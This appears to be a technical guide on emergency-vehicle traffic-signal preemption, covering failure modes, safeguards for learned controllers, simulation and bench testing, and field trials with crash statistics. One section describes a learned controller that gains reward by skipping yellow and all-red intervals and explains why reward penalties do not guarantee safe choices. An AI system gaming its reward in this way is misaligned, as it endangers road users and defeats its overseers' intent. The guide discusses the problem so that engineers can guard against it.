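| Given: the wrong road gets the green | The reported position is on a parallel road | The software sends no request until the position fits only one approach | Feed in positions ten metres off |
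| Given: side-street cars back up across the next junction | The hold is long, or a learned controller misjudges unfamiliar traffic | The hold ends before the queue reaches the next junction | Simulate a long hold in the busiest hour |
| Too late: a queue still blocks the engine | The software is slow or has crashed | The fixed check-in point sends the request anyway | Freeze the software during an approach |
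| Wrong order: a driver turns left into the engine's path | The left-turn arrow goes out while oncoming traffic still has green | Oncoming traffic gets a red before the arrow goes out | Step through every change of lights in the workshop |
| Too short: cross traffic enters while the engine is in the junction | The request drops | The green lasts until the engine has cleared the junction | Cut the request as a slow engine crosses the stop line |
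| Too long: side-street drivers lose patience and run the red | The emitter stays on after the engine parks | The controller stops serving the request after a limit | Park an engine nearby with its emitter running |

The wrong-order row comes from TxDOT's *Emergency Preemption*, which deals with flashing yellow arrows. Before preemption switches off the arrow for drivers turning left across the engine's path, the controller must bring the through traffic to a full red. Otherwise preemption creates the left-turn trap that the arrow was meant to prevent.

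A good test checks what happens on the road as well as the programmed settings. The railway checklist in TxDOT's *Maintenance and Operations* includes both. Technicians compare the programmed times with the design form and, if a train passes during the visit, verify that the green for clearing the tracks does not end before the gates go down.

### When the request drops at the stop line

In the handbook's format, an entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. In the "too short" row, the signal controller stops holding green too soon, while the fire engine is still in the junction, which releases cross traffic into the engine's path.

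The checklist suggests several causes. An optical detector has a narrow field of view, eight degrees in one installation, and can lose an emitter that comes too close or swings wide to turn. A cloud message can arrive late. The software can wrongly register the engine as having passed, perhaps because its geofence ends at the stop line. The crew can switch off its emergency lights early because the fire is very close.

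Suppose the junction is 90 feet wide and the engine is 40 feet long, so the engine must travel 130 feet from the stop line to clear it. The request drops as the engine's front bumper crosses the line, and the controller immediately starts a four-second yellow and a two-second all-red. The engine clears the junction in three seconds at 30 miles an hour, but if it is moving at only 10, perhaps because it is weaving between stopped cars, it needs nine. Cross traffic then gets a green light after six seconds, while the engine is still in the far half of the junction. Drivers starting from rest will probably see it, but one who arrives at speed just as the light turns green may not brake in time.

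Many systems already wait briefly before treating a lost request as finished. If the controller waits five seconds, as suggested earlier for missing messages, cross traffic gets its green after 11 seconds. That protects an engine travelling at 8 miles an hour or more. To protect one travelling at 5 miles an hour, the controller has to wait 12 seconds instead of five.

A longer timer still cannot cover every case. If the request drops when the slow engine is 50 feet short of the line, the engine enters on green seven seconds later. The green ends at 12 seconds and cross traffic starts at 18, but the engine is still in the junction at 24. The controller therefore needs confirmation that the engine has left, either from a detector beyond the junction or from the engine's reported position. The timer is only a backup for when that confirmation does not arrive.

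A suitable requirement would be: "Hold green until the whole vehicle is reported beyond the junction. If no such report arrives, hold for 12 seconds after the last valid message." In normal operation, the side street waits no longer than before, because the hold ends when the engine clears the junction. The requirement needs an exception so that trains can still end the hold. The test should cut the request at several distances before and after the stop line, with the vehicle travelling at 5, 10 and 30 miles an hour.

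An existing setting may not do this. *NTCIP 1202 Version 04* (Joint Committee on the NTCIP, 2025), a draft of the American standard for communicating with signal controllers, lists a "minimum dwell" for preemption. If that minimum starts with the green, it may run out long before a slow fire engine arrives.

### Requests that never end

The opposite fault, a preemption that doesn't end, is easier to produce. ITE's *Preemption and Priority* (2022), a training course for signal engineers, explains that the controller serves the preemption phase until the request's input switches off. If a crew parks near a junction with its emitter running, the signal can stay in preemption indefinitely, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Conduct rigorous testing prior to deployment of an emergency preemption system* (2006). Factory-fitted emitters usually switch off when the driver selects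 "park", but technicians in Plano, Texas, and in Fairfax County had to design their own cut-offs for emitters they had installed locally.

Faulty equipment can also create requests when no emergency vehicle is present. Controllers have a memory setting that keeps a request until they serve it. The National Academies recommend leaving it on so that real requests are not lost, but note that it can cause phantom preemptions when a detector is defective. Engineers can make the controller ignore a request until it has lasted a few seconds. This filters out brief false detections but leaves less time to change the signal before a real emergency vehicle arrives.

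The usual protection against a stuck request is a maximum duration. After that time, the controller should ignore the request until it stops and starts again. Otherwise the stuck emitter would immediately trigger another preemption.

If the limit on how long a request can hold a green is too short, an engine can lose its green before it reaches the intersection. For example, an engine that requests a green from 1,400 feet away and then slows to 10 miles an hour in heavy traffic needs 95 seconds to reach the stop line. A 60-second limit would end its green while it was still 520 feet away. Extending the limit only while the engine keeps getting closer would not help an engine stuck in a solid queue, which needs the green to move the cars ahead. The parking brake helps distinguish that engine from one that has arrived, because crews set the brake on arrival but normally not while waiting in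 a queue.

### Outages and power cuts

Miovision treats an outage and a stuck request as separate risks, but an outage can cause a stuck request. If the cloud link fails before a fire engine sends a request, the signals keep their normal timing and the engine may meet a red light. If the link fails while a signal is being held green for the engine, the controller never receives the cancellation. The request then stays active unless it has an expiry time, and if that time is too short, the green may end while the engine is in the junction. "Normal signal timing" is therefore the right response to an outage only when no vehicle is depending on the green.

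A cloud outage can disable signal priority at every junction on the route at once, whereas a broken roadside detector affects only one. The crew should get a warning in the cab or by radio, because they could easily mistake a series of red lights for bad luck rather than a fault. They should get the same warning if a junction's timing plan is missing. Miovision rates a missing plan as likely, so the software should not activate any junction until an engineer has loaded and checked its plan.

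A power cut may turn off the signals, which makes preemption impossible. A battery in the cabinet can keep the lights working, but preemption also needs power for the detector or modem. If the detector or modem has no backup power, the signals look normal to the crew but do not respond to requests. Routing software should treat junctions without power as slow and unprotected. When the power returns, the controller should discard any request it stored before the cut, since the vehicle that sent it has probably gone.

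If the conflict monitor has put the signals into flashing red, the preemption software must leave them there because it cannot detect whether the fault that caused the flashing is still present.

### When crews come to expect green

Crews still have to slow or stop at a red light, but they get less practice at it when preemption nearly always works. A crew that passes ten junctions on each trip meets a failure about once in ten trips if preemption works at 99 junctions in 100, and about once in a hundred trips if it works at 999 in 1,000. The crew may be much less ready for the rarer failure. At 40 miles an hour, a driver who takes an extra second and a half to react travels another 88 feet, almost the full width of the junction in the earlier example.

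Peruzzi (2019), in *Forensic Engineering Analysis of the Alleged Failure of an Emergency Vehicle Traffic*, investigated a crash that shows preemption cannot always give a fast driver a green light in time. A police officer joining a pursuit entered a junction on red at about 89 miles an hour and hit a driver who had a green light. The driver died the next day. Her light had been green for about three seconds and had to stay green for at least five, followed by three seconds of yellow and two and a half of all-red. The officer's green was therefore at least seven seconds away, and the car would have covered more than 900 feet in that time.

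Lawyers for the victim's estate had hired Peruzzi to help with a case against the manufacturer and the municipality. Peruzzi concluded that the preemption system had worked and that the officer was driving too fast for the signals to respond. This conclusion is more credible because it did not help the case against the manufacturer.

Peruzzi found a fault in the confirmation lights. They should have started flashing as soon as the system triggered preemption, but they were programmed to wait for the green light, so a driver approaching a red light could not tell whether the request had got through.

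The crash is weak evidence of over-reliance. Video from the police car shows that the officer had already driven through other equipped junctions before their lights changed, so he was probably not counting on a green. The crash does support requiring a unit in the cab that warns drivers when they are going too fast for a junction to reliably give them a green in time. Engineers can calculate that speed limit for each junction. Crews also need to learn that a confirmation light means only that the request has arrived.

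### Queues and unfamiliar traffic

A network can jam even when every junction follows its own rules correctly. At 25 feet per car, a side-street block 325 feet long holds 13 cars per lane. If preemption holds the side street at red for 65 seconds and one car joins each lane every five seconds, the block fills and the next cars stop in the junction behind it. If the ambulance's route passes through that junction, the preemption meant to clear its way has blocked it. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, forcing an immediate green at every junction caused queues to spread this way. The network served an average of 1,654 vehicles per trial, compared with 1,842 under fixed-timing preemption.

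A learned controller may also respond badly to traffic unlike what it was trained on. With three times as much traffic as in training, the ambulance's average time in the same study rose from 88.6 to 134.7 seconds, and the delay per driver for other traffic rose from 11.3 to 28.4 seconds. The software still beat fixed-timing preemption by 37%, but the test changed only the amount of traffic on the same simulated grid. A closed road or a broken detector also changes the traffic pattern the software detects. If a failed detector reports no cars, the software receives the same reading as it would from an empty road, so it may hold a green while an undetected queue grows.

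A separate program can compare the current readings with the training data and switch the learned controller off if they look unusual. It will sometimes miss a new situation because each reading is ordinary and only the combination is new, as when a road is empty but the one feeding it is full. It will also raise false alarms, which add up over a trip. On a 90-second trip with a decision every five seconds, a 1% false-alarm rate per decision would switch the controller off on about one trip in six, if the errors were independent.

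### Why a penalty in the reward is no guarantee

A designer might try to prevent dangerous actions by subtracting points for them in training. In the earlier reward example, the software gained 300 points by skipping six seconds of yellow and all-red. Suppose that the penalty for a collision is 10,000 points and that one skip in 100 causes a collision. The average penalty per skip is then 100 points, which is less than the 300 gained, so the software learns to skip. If the penalty is raised to 100,000 points, the average becomes 1,000, and the software should learn not to skip.

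Even then, the software has only learned that skipping is penalized in the simulated situations it was trained on. It can choose wrongly in a new situation, and the training penalty does not block the command to skip at the junction. The learned queue budget in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* has the same weakness.

An action filter uses hand-written rules to remove every action that is not allowed in the current situation before the software chooses. Researchers call this shielding. Suppose a model gives a 70% preference to ending the side street's green, 20% to leaving it and 10% to extending it. If the minimum green has not finished, the filter removes the first option, and the other two rise to 67% and 33%. If the rules are complete and their information is correct, shielding guarantees that the model cannot choose a forbidden action in any traffic conditions.

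Filters often miss harm that builds up gradually. A rule may permit each five-second extension of a green, yet 20 extensions in a row keep the side street waiting for 100 seconds. The rules therefore need limits on totals as well as on single steps. They must also always allow at least one safe action, or the software will have nothing to choose.

### An independent check on each command

A filter usually runs on the same computer as the model, so one fault can disable both. An independent check is a separate, simpler program that examines each command before the controller accepts it. It might reject a request for an approach with no preemption plan, a hold that has exceeded its limit, or any attempt to change the controller's timing settings.

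The value of checking the planning software's commands depends on how independent the check is of that software. If the software sends one bad command in 1,000, the check misses one bad command in 100, and their failures are independent, one command in 100,000 is both bad and accepted. But if both programs read the same wrong position, the check may accept every bad command that results. The check therefore needs some information of its own, such as the dispatch record or a detector in the road.

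The signal controller provides another check. Peruzzi notes that the junction's permit and state law set minimum green, yellow and walk times that the controller must observe during preemption. These limits hold even if everything upstream has failed, unless the controller itself has a fault of the kind Gao and Liu found. However, the limits don't protect against a request for the wrong road.

### Time limits, fallbacks and human takeover

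A correct decision can be harmful if it arrives late. The learned controller in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* takes 2.3 milliseconds per decision on a powerful processor, while VLMLight's language models took up to 11.5 seconds. The receiving equipment should set a deadline, perhaps half a second, and discard any decision that misses it. The timer has to run on that equipment because the computer making the decisions may crash and send no warning. A deadline limits the delay, but a decision that arrives on time may still be a bad one.

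If the learned software misses its deadline, the system can fall back first to the fixed check-in point and then, if requests cannot get through at all, to normal signal timing without preemption. It should stay at the lower stage until the call is over, since switching back and forth would make the lights harder for the crew to predict. Normal timing gives everyone at the junction a familiar sequence with full yellow and all-red intervals, but it does not help the patient, and switching to it during a hold can have the same effect as a dropped request. The controller should therefore use its own timer to finish any hold in progress before it returns to normal timing.

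People can correct some faults that automatic limits miss. A dispatcher may know that a call is over although the priority request is still active, and a traffic operator may see on camera that a queue has reached the next junction. But if the operator takes 20 seconds to notice and 10 to act, a fire engine at 30 miles an hour travels a quarter of a mile in that time. Manual takeover therefore suits stuck requests and blocked routes, but it is far too slow for a request that drops when the vehicle is at the stop line, because the yellow and all-red last only six seconds.

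An operator's commands should pass through the same checks as the software's, because a person in a hurry can also try to cut a pedestrian's crossing time short. Manual control also needs to expire after a set time. Otherwise, a command left in place when the operator's connection fails or shift ends would hold the side street at red, as a stuck emitter would.

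## Testing in simulation and with real controllers

Before preemption software controls a real junction, engineers can test it in four stages: a model of traffic flow, a simulation of individual vehicles, the same simulation connected to real controller software, and a physical controller on a workshop bench. The later stages are slower but reveal faults that the earlier ones cannot. The earlier stages are worth running first because engineers can run thousands of trials and find the worst ideas quickly.

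### Flow models

A flow model represents traffic as a quantity moving along the road rather than as individual cars. LightSim, the simulator behind *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, divides each road into 75-metre cells, which hold about 11 cars each, and updates the number of cars in each cell every five seconds. The number that move forward in one step is the smallest of the number of cars in the cell, a third of the empty spaces in the next cell, and the road's capacity of about three cars per step. If one cell holds six cars and the next holds eight, only one car moves. Because cars can't enter a full cell, queues grow backwards from a red light, as they do on a real street.

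LightSim can reveal when a controller lets a side street fill until it blocks the next junction, or keeps switching the lights unnecessarily. It cannot reveal collisions because it does not model individual vehicles. It also cannot represent a four-second yellow properly because its shortest time step is five seconds.

In the simulation, the ambulance is a point that moves through cells. Its speed depends only on the signal and on how full its cell is, so in a half-full cell it travels at half speed. Drivers do not react to the siren, and the ambulance cannot squeeze past them or use the oncoming lane.

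These simplifications make LightSim faster. It produces the study's 5,000 training trips in about 7.5 minutes, compared with an estimated 46 minutes in SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator that models every vehicle. Saving under 40 minutes may matter to a researcher who repeats the process many times, but it is a poor reason to leave individual vehicles out of a final test.

The study compares the two simulators by ranking four control methods by the ambulance's travel time in each. It reports a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings. Two methods must have tied, because with four methods and no ties the highest possible value below 1 is 0.8. Even identical rankings of four methods would occur by chance one time in 24. The comparison also left out the Decision Transformer, the learned controller with the best results, so it doesn't show whether that controller would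 keep its lead in SUMO.

### Simulating and calibrating individual vehicles

In a vehicle-by-vehicle simulation, equations determine how each driver keeps a distance, changes lanes and stops. The simulation can show a fire engine trapped behind a car that has no room to move aside, or a queue that starts moving too late. The reliability of the results depends on calibration, which means adjusting the equations until the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

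To calibrate speeds in their model of the Georgia road, Guin and colleagues used six months of GPS positions from 17 fire-station vehicles. They kept only return trips with the emergency lights off, when crews drive much like anyone else. Speeds on open road averaged 52 miles an hour. They then measured the time between successive cars at road detectors and adjusted the simulated drivers until they left similar gaps, averaging 2.3 to 2.4 seconds.

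Validation compares the model with data not used to set its parameters. Simulated cars took 857 seconds to drive the 6.2 miles, 11% less than the 960 seconds in a regional traffic database and 4% more than the 825 seconds from Google Maps. Both differences are within the 15% that federal guidance allows.

That is a fairly loose test, because the two field figures differ by 135 seconds, nearly as much as preemption saved in the simulation. The Google figures came from one Friday in July 2021, whereas the signal plans dated from October 2019. A total travel time can also look right when too much delay at one junction cancels too little at another, so engineers should compare queues and delays at each junction.

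The validation covered ordinary traffic but not the fire engine. The team's satellite data also included emergency trips, and comparing these with the simulated engine's trips would test the result that matters most to a city.

In simulation, a fire engine's travel time depends heavily on how other drivers respond. Guin and colleagues had no video of drivers pulling over, so they interviewed emergency staff, including a county fire chief. In the resulting model, drivers start to respond when the engine is within 150 feet, and those in slow traffic hesitate for up to 15 seconds. In a second version, everyone pulls over immediately. Without any preemption, that change saved the engine about 170 seconds, more than preemption saved when nobody pulled over. An untested assumption about drivers can therefore affect the result more than the choice of preemption software.

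### Running the real controller software

A simulator's built-in signal controller only imitates a real one, so it may accept a command that street equipment would delay or reject. In a software-in-the-loop test, the simulator sends detector readings to the actual controller program, which runs on an ordinary computer and sends back the state of the lights. The test can reveal an ignored request, a conflict with a minimum green time, or a wrongly programmed preemption plan.

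Guin and colleagues used MaxTime, the program that runs many of Georgia's signals. With MaxTime's default setting for recovery after the engine had passed, side-street journeys took longer than with the simulator's built-in controller, but with the longest-waiting-first setting described earlier, they were somewhat shorter. Testing only with the built-in controller would not have shown that the recovery setting mattered.

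On an ordinary workstation, Roy and colleagues ran their simulations at about five times real time without the learned model and four times with it. The model therefore adds roughly 0.05 seconds of computing to each simulated second, which is fast enough for use at real intersections. At the slower rate, their 160 simulations of 90 minutes each would take about 60 hours on one machine.

The test leaves out the radio or mobile link, the wiring and the cabinet's own processor. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that communication delays and slower field computers could change the timing.

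### Putting a physical controller on the bench

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the simulator to a real controller. An interface turns simulated detections into electrical signals or network messages, and reads which lights the controller has switched on. Engineers can include the conflict monitor and the request receiver, then unplug a cable or cut the power during a preemption. This can reveal a reversed connection, a late message, an outdated program in the controller, or a stored request that becomes active again after a restart.

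An early study by Nelson and Bullock (2000), summarised by Guin and colleagues, connected simulated traffic at four junctions in Lafayette, Indiana, to signal controllers and compared three ways of returning to coordination after preemption. Lengthening or shortening the cycle by a limited amount worked best in most cases. A single preemption had little or no effect on overall travel time, though the result depended partly on how much spare time the cycle contained.

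A physical controller runs in real time, so 160 simulations of 90 minutes each would take ten days. Engineers therefore have to choose which cases to test on the bench, starting with those that caused problems in software and those that involve power, wiring or delay. Bench tests still cannot show how a siren affects a nervous driver, whether a tree blocks the radio signal, or whether a road is in the right place on the map.

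### What the test set should contain

A test set should include a normal rush hour and the conditions most likely to make the software fail. The settings below are examples.

| Condition | What to simulate | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic level | Half the usual rush-hour traffic, the usual amount, and well above it | A queue reaches the next junction |
| Random seeds | Many traffic patterns, with the engine arriving at every point in the cycle | A good average hides a few very slow trips |
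| Pedestrians | A slow walker steps off the kerb just before the request | The main road gets a green while the person is still crossing |
| Two emergency vehicles | One follows the other by 200 seconds; then two approach on crossing roads | One loses its green too late to stop |
| Lost messages | Silences of 1 to 30 seconds, starting at different distances | The green ends early or never ends |
| Wrong position | A steady ten-metre error towards a parallel road | The wrong road gets the green |
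| Blocked lane | A car stops in front of the engine for two minutes | Junctions ahead hold side streets at red for nothing |
| Unseen layout | Junctions that the developers left out of training | The software does worse than a conventional system |

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance events in a simulation, such as when each car arrives. Runs with the same seed start with the same traffic, so they are not fully independent. Roy and colleagues used only five seeds for their 160 runs. Developers should keep all runs from some seeds out of training, or they may test a model on traffic it was trained on. Guin and colleagues tested an earlier version with new seeds and found no significant change.

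Their other tests, described earlier, cover only part of the table. They never increased traffic, sent two fire engines along crossing roads, or tried the model on a different road. A blocked-lane test would also need a different model of the fire engine, because theirs may not enter the oncoming lanes.

Tests should simulate faults in detectors as well as in messages. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest missed an average of 29% of their measurements. A realistic test would therefore fix a quarter of the detectors at zero for the whole run.

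The number of runs limits what a test without failures can prove. If a serious fault never appears in *n* independent runs, engineers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 32 such runs, the fault could still affect as many as about one trip in 11. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without the fault, and the conclusion applies only to the kinds of traffic simulated.

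### What to measure

Average travel time alone is a poor measure because it can hide rare, long delays. Suppose one system always takes 450 seconds, while another takes 430 seconds on 49 trips and 900 on the fiftieth. The second has the better average, 439 seconds, but one patient waits seven and a half minutes longer than under the first system. A report should therefore also give the time of the slowest trip, the average of the slowest 5%, and the conditions that produced them.

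Counting near-collisions in a simulation requires a measurable definition. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. Al Rafi and colleagues count a conflict when this falls below 1.5 seconds. A car 40 feet from another and closing at 20 miles an hour would count, because its time to collision is about 1.4 seconds. The totals are more useful for comparing two systems in the same simulator than for predicting crashes.

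The test should record each shortened crossing interval and how far the pedestrian still had to walk when traffic got a green light. It should also count all commands that violate the rules, including those that a filter or the controller rejected before they reached the lights. A system with hundreds of rejected commands is relying heavily on its last safeguard, even if no violations occur on the street.

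Measurements of side-street delay should include drivers who turn and cars still queuing when the simulation ends. Guin and colleagues measured only vehicles going straight, so that turning delays would not confound the comparison. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out left-turning drivers, who may wait longest.

Recovery time is easiest to measure with paired runs, which use the same random seed with and without preemption. The side street has recovered when its delays in the two runs match again. In the Georgia simulations, the effect on other traffic had mostly disappeared by about the seventh cycle after the engine entered the road. With 160-second cycles, that is nearly 19 minutes, including the engine's journey.

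### A fair baseline

The size of an improvement depends on the baseline. Roy and colleagues' learned model cut the engine's travel time by 26% compared with no preemption, 19% compared with a fixed check-in point, and 8% compared with the queue-based rule. The first figure is relevant only to cities without preemption.

The choice of baseline matters in ordinary signal control too. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) compares a learned controller with both a fixed timing plan and a controller that adjusts its green times to the queues. The queue-responsive controller is the fairer baseline because it represents current practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compares a learned controller with an optimised conventional one that responds to traffic, and finds 11% to 32%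 less delay with the learned controller. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), a learned controller was only slightly better than MOVA, a commercial adaptive system.

Learned control may still be worthwhile, since it outperformed both the optimised controller and MOVA. But a fair comparison requires tuning the conventional system as much as the learned one. For preemption, engineers should try several check-in distances for the conventional system, choose the one that works best on the training traffic, and then test both systems on new traffic. Both should also receive the same vehicle positions and obey the same yellow, all-red and pedestrian times. Otherwise, engineers may attribute to learning a gain that came from earlier notice of the emergency vehicle.

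### From simulator to street

A learned controller can perform worse on the street than in simulation because it has adapted to details of the simulator that do not match real traffic. Al Rafi and colleagues measured this loss for general signal control, without emergency vehicles, using a second simulator in place of the street. They trained controllers in one simulator, matched the two simulators so that average travel times differed by no more than 19 seconds, and then changed one thing at a time in the second. Every kind of change made the controllers perform worse, and some added hundreds of seconds or more to the average journey.

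Delay between a command and its effect reduced performance the most. The controllers were trained with commands that took effect immediately, then tested with delays of 20 to 60 seconds, modelled on signals that display a countdown. American signals usually have no countdown, but on the roads in the earlier examples, a signal controller that lets a pedestrian finish crossing can take 18 to 29 seconds to give the engine a green. Software trained with instant changes could therefore encounter delays near the low end of the tested range.

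Simply including the delay in training recovered little of the lost performance. The methods that worked predicted what traffic would look like when the command took effect. A preemption system likewise needs to plan for the queue that will be there when the light turns green, rather than the queue at the time of the request.

Rules that forbid certain signal changes caused some of the smallest losses. Adding the action filter described earlier improved every method the team tried it with, which is another reason to use one from the start.

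Faulty sensors and unfamiliar driving were harder to correct for. One popular remedy, domain randomisation, varies conditions such as sensor noise and braking during training so that the controller learns to handle a range of them. It often helped, but no remedy for these two problems worked on every road and in every setting. When detectors failed completely, even the best remedy sometimes left traffic worse off than no remedy. The largest losses tended to occur on congested roads, where preemption can help most.

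The true losses could be larger or smaller. The study used a single random seed, left out pedestrians and mostly changed one factor at a time, whereas a real street differs from a simulator in many ways at once. It also generally scored each controller on its five best evaluations, which makes performance look better than it was overall.

A city can narrow the gap by first measuring how often detectors fail on its own streets, how long a request takes to produce a green, and how soon drivers pull over. It should put those figures into the simulator before training, and the final tests should also cover somewhat worse values. Conventional preemption has to be tested under the same conditions, because late messages and long queues delay it too. On the Georgia road, the learned model's lead over the queue-based rule was only 8%, so it would disappear if moving from simulation to the street slowed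 the engine about 8% more under the learned model than under the rule.

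## Trials on public roads, approval and monitoring

Only trials on real roads can show how much time preemption saves and whether it prevents crashes. Cities have measured both since the 1970s, mostly by comparing results before and after installing conventional equipment. None of the main field studies involved a learned controller.

### Denver, St. Paul and Plano

Denver's fire department timed its crews for 90 days in autumn 1977, before it had signal preemption, and for 90 days in spring 1978, when it did. The study area had three fire stations and 75 signalised junctions. According to Fire Engineering's *Traffic Control System Cuts Time and Accidents*, a firefighter on each vehicle started a stopwatch on leaving the station and stopped it at the end of a set stretch of a common route. The US Department of Transportation's *Time Study of the Effectiveness of the Opticom Traffic Control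 System* (2001) reports that times fell by 14% to 23%, or about 70 seconds on a typical route with three to six signals.

The saving is plausible, but traffic and weather also change between autumn and spring, and the people timing with stopwatches knew whether the equipment was on. The department reported a reduction of 23%, the top of the range.

The best-known crash figure, a 71% fall in emergency vehicle crashes in St. Paul, has a weaker basis. A Federal Highway Administration fact sheet still cites it, but the source is a 1977 study that the city's fire chief sent to a councilman as a letter. The yearly counts given earlier, which come from the same study, imply a fall of only 59%. The higher figure may refer to crashes per emergency response, but the fact sheet does not explain it.

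The federal database of crash-reduction estimates lists a similar figure, 70%, for St. Paul. The entry, CMF Clearinghouse's *Install emergency vehicle pre-emption systems* (2009), is labeled "Cannot Be Rated" because the study behind it only repeats an earlier evaluation. The St. Paul results in several federal documents therefore probably all come from one small study.

Plano, Texas, had seven crashes at signalised junctions from 1981 to 1983 and only four in the 20 or more years after it installed preemption. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because if the crash rate had stayed the same, the probability of seven or more of the 11 crashes falling in the first three years would be less than 1 in 1,000. But a city may install preemption because it has just had a few bad years, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Crew training, vehicles and the way crashes were recorded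 may also have changed over two decades.

### Recent deployments

Cloud systems log every request, so they could provide much better evidence than stopwatch timings. But so far, many of the published figures come from the companies that sell the systems.

Applied Information sells a system called Glance. According to BriefGlance's *Smart Tech Gives First Responders a Crucial Green Light* (2026), emergency vehicles using it made 1.5 million trips in 2025 and received 5.4 million green lights. The company puts the saving at 11 seconds per green, or 16,500 hours in total. That total is the number of green lights multiplied by 11 seconds, so its accuracy depends on the 11-second figure, and the article does not explain how that figure was measured. If the company measured the saving only at lights that would otherwise have been red, the total is too high. The article also credits Glance with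 a 10% cut in response times in Hillsborough County, Florida, but does not describe a study.

*Safer Streets, Smarter Signals* reports Panasonic's analysis of its own system in a western US state from January to May 2025. Ambulances and fire engines crossed junctions on red 49% of the time without preemption and still did so 24% of the time with it. This measure is useful because crossing on red is the danger that preemption is meant to remove. The comparison could mislead, though, if the crossings without preemption happened at busier junctions or times of day.

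The time saved also depends on how long vehicles were delayed beforehand. The Federal Highway Administration's fact sheet cites a 2023 presentation in which the average delay per junction fell from seven seconds to one. That is a saving of six seconds, compared with 30 to 45 seconds on Fairfax County's congested main road. A city should therefore measure its own delays before relying on another city's result.

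In a Dutch trial, road inspectors requested absolute priority at nine connected signals. *The Role of C-ITS in Reducing Emergency Service Travel Time* (Smets, 2025) reports results from the traffic-data company BeMobile showing that journeys took 15% less time, with 71% fewer stops. An ambulance might benefit less if, without priority, its crew would have edged through red lights where an inspector would wait.

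Michigan began its own study only in January 2026, and Michigan State University is due to finish it in November 2027. In *Traffic Signal Pre-emption Effectiveness in Michigan* (2026), the Michigan Department of Transportation acknowledges that it does not know how many of the state's systems work as designed, or whether the working ones deliver the expected benefits. Emergency services buy the equipment, but the department helps pay to run and maintain it.

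### How many crashes preemption could prevent

A 2006 Federal Highway Administration study counted about 80 fatal crashes a year involving emergency vehicles in the United States over the previous decade. It found that more than a quarter of emergency vehicle crashes happened at signalised junctions. That share comes from a database of fatal crashes, so it implies roughly 20 fatal crashes a year at signals. Panasonic gives a newer figure of 198 people killed in 2023, but this is a count of deaths rather than crashes and includes all locations.

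Erneberg and colleagues, cited by Smets, estimate that Europe has 88,000 emergency vehicle crashes a year, 37,900 of them at junctions. They also estimate that preemption across Europe could prevent more than 19,000 crashes. That is about half of the junction crashes, so they appear to have applied their estimated 50% reduction in risk to every junction. The real number would be lower, since many junctions have no signals to preempt.

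### How long a crash study takes

Crashes are rare enough that a real improvement can take years to show up in one city's records. Suppose a large city averages 20 emergency vehicle crashes a year and preemption reduces the average to 14. If crashes happen independently, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of its average. With one year of data before preemption and one year after, the expected difference is 6, with a standard deviation of √(20 + 14), or about 5.8. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 30% of the time.

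With more years, the difference grows faster than the random variation:

| Years before and after | Crashes before | Crashes after | Difference | Standard deviation | Difference ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 12 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 56 | 24 | 11.7 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 160 | 112 | 48 | 16.5 | 2.9 |

Researchers usually want the value in the last column to exceed 1.96, which takes about four years of data on each side. Because the actual counts will vary around these averages, a study of that length would still miss a real 30% fall nearly half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about seven and a half years on each side.

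Five similar cities that pooled their records could gather as much crash data in about ten months as one city could in four years. They would also need comparison junctions without preemption, because the number of crashes can fall for other reasons.

A trial can produce results sooner if it measures events that are more frequent than crashes, such as crossing intersections on red. If the true rates match the 49% and 24% that Panasonic reports, 100 intersection crossings in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. A city could collect that data within days or weeks. Red-light crossings are only a proxy for crashes, but a system that does not reduce them is unlikely to prevent many crashes.

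### Showing that dangerous failures are rare

A trial must also look for dangers that the new software creates, such as a green light for the wrong road. If each preemption has a probability *p* of a dangerous failure, the chance of *n* preemptions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the same as for simulation tests.

To show that dangerous failures occur in fewer than one in 100,000 preemptions, a city needs 300,000 preemptions without such a failure. At 500 preemptions a day, that takes 600 days. A single dangerous failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 preemptions, or roughly 950 days.

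Few trials include 300,000 runs. Hillsborough County, which reports 600,000 preemptions a year, would reach that number in six months, while a trial at six junctions with five preemptions a day each would take 27 years. Detroit's 90-day pilot could detect only fairly common faults.

A target of one dangerous failure per 100,000 preemptions is not especially strict. It would allow one every 200 days at 500 preemptions a day, and 54 across the 5.4 million greens that Applied Information reports for 2025.

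The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. Thousands of fault-free runs at one junction provide little evidence about another where a service road runs beside the main road. A road trial can find common faults and wrong assumptions, but the argument that rare failures will not hurt anyone has to rely mainly on the signal controller's fixed limits and the independent check on each command. Engineers can test both directly by sending them thousands of bad commands on a test bench.

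### A staged trial

Fairfax County's preemption project is an early example of a staged trial. In 1997, fire and rescue officials proposed equipping whole main roads with signal preemption, but the plan stalled over concerns about its effect on the state's signal network. Virginia's transport department then proposed a test, which took place on a 1.3-mile stretch of U.S. 1 with seven signals. After reviewing the results in late 2003, the department authorised preemption on all 13 miles of U.S. 1 in the county.

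Learned software needs an additional stage in which it receives live data and records each request it would have sent, while the existing system controls the lights. Engineers can compare these requests with the route the vehicle took to find wrong approaches, missed deadlines and requests for vehicles that turned off. This stage cannot show how an earlier green would have affected a queue, because the software did not change the lights.

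| Stage | What the software may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Record the requests it would send | It chooses the right approach and meets its deadline at every junction planned for the trial |
| A few junctions | Send requests while staff watch | Greens are late less often than with conventional preemption, and side-street queues stay within the agreed limit |
| Wider use | Send requests at all hours, with a few junctions added at a time | New junctions perform as well as the original ones |

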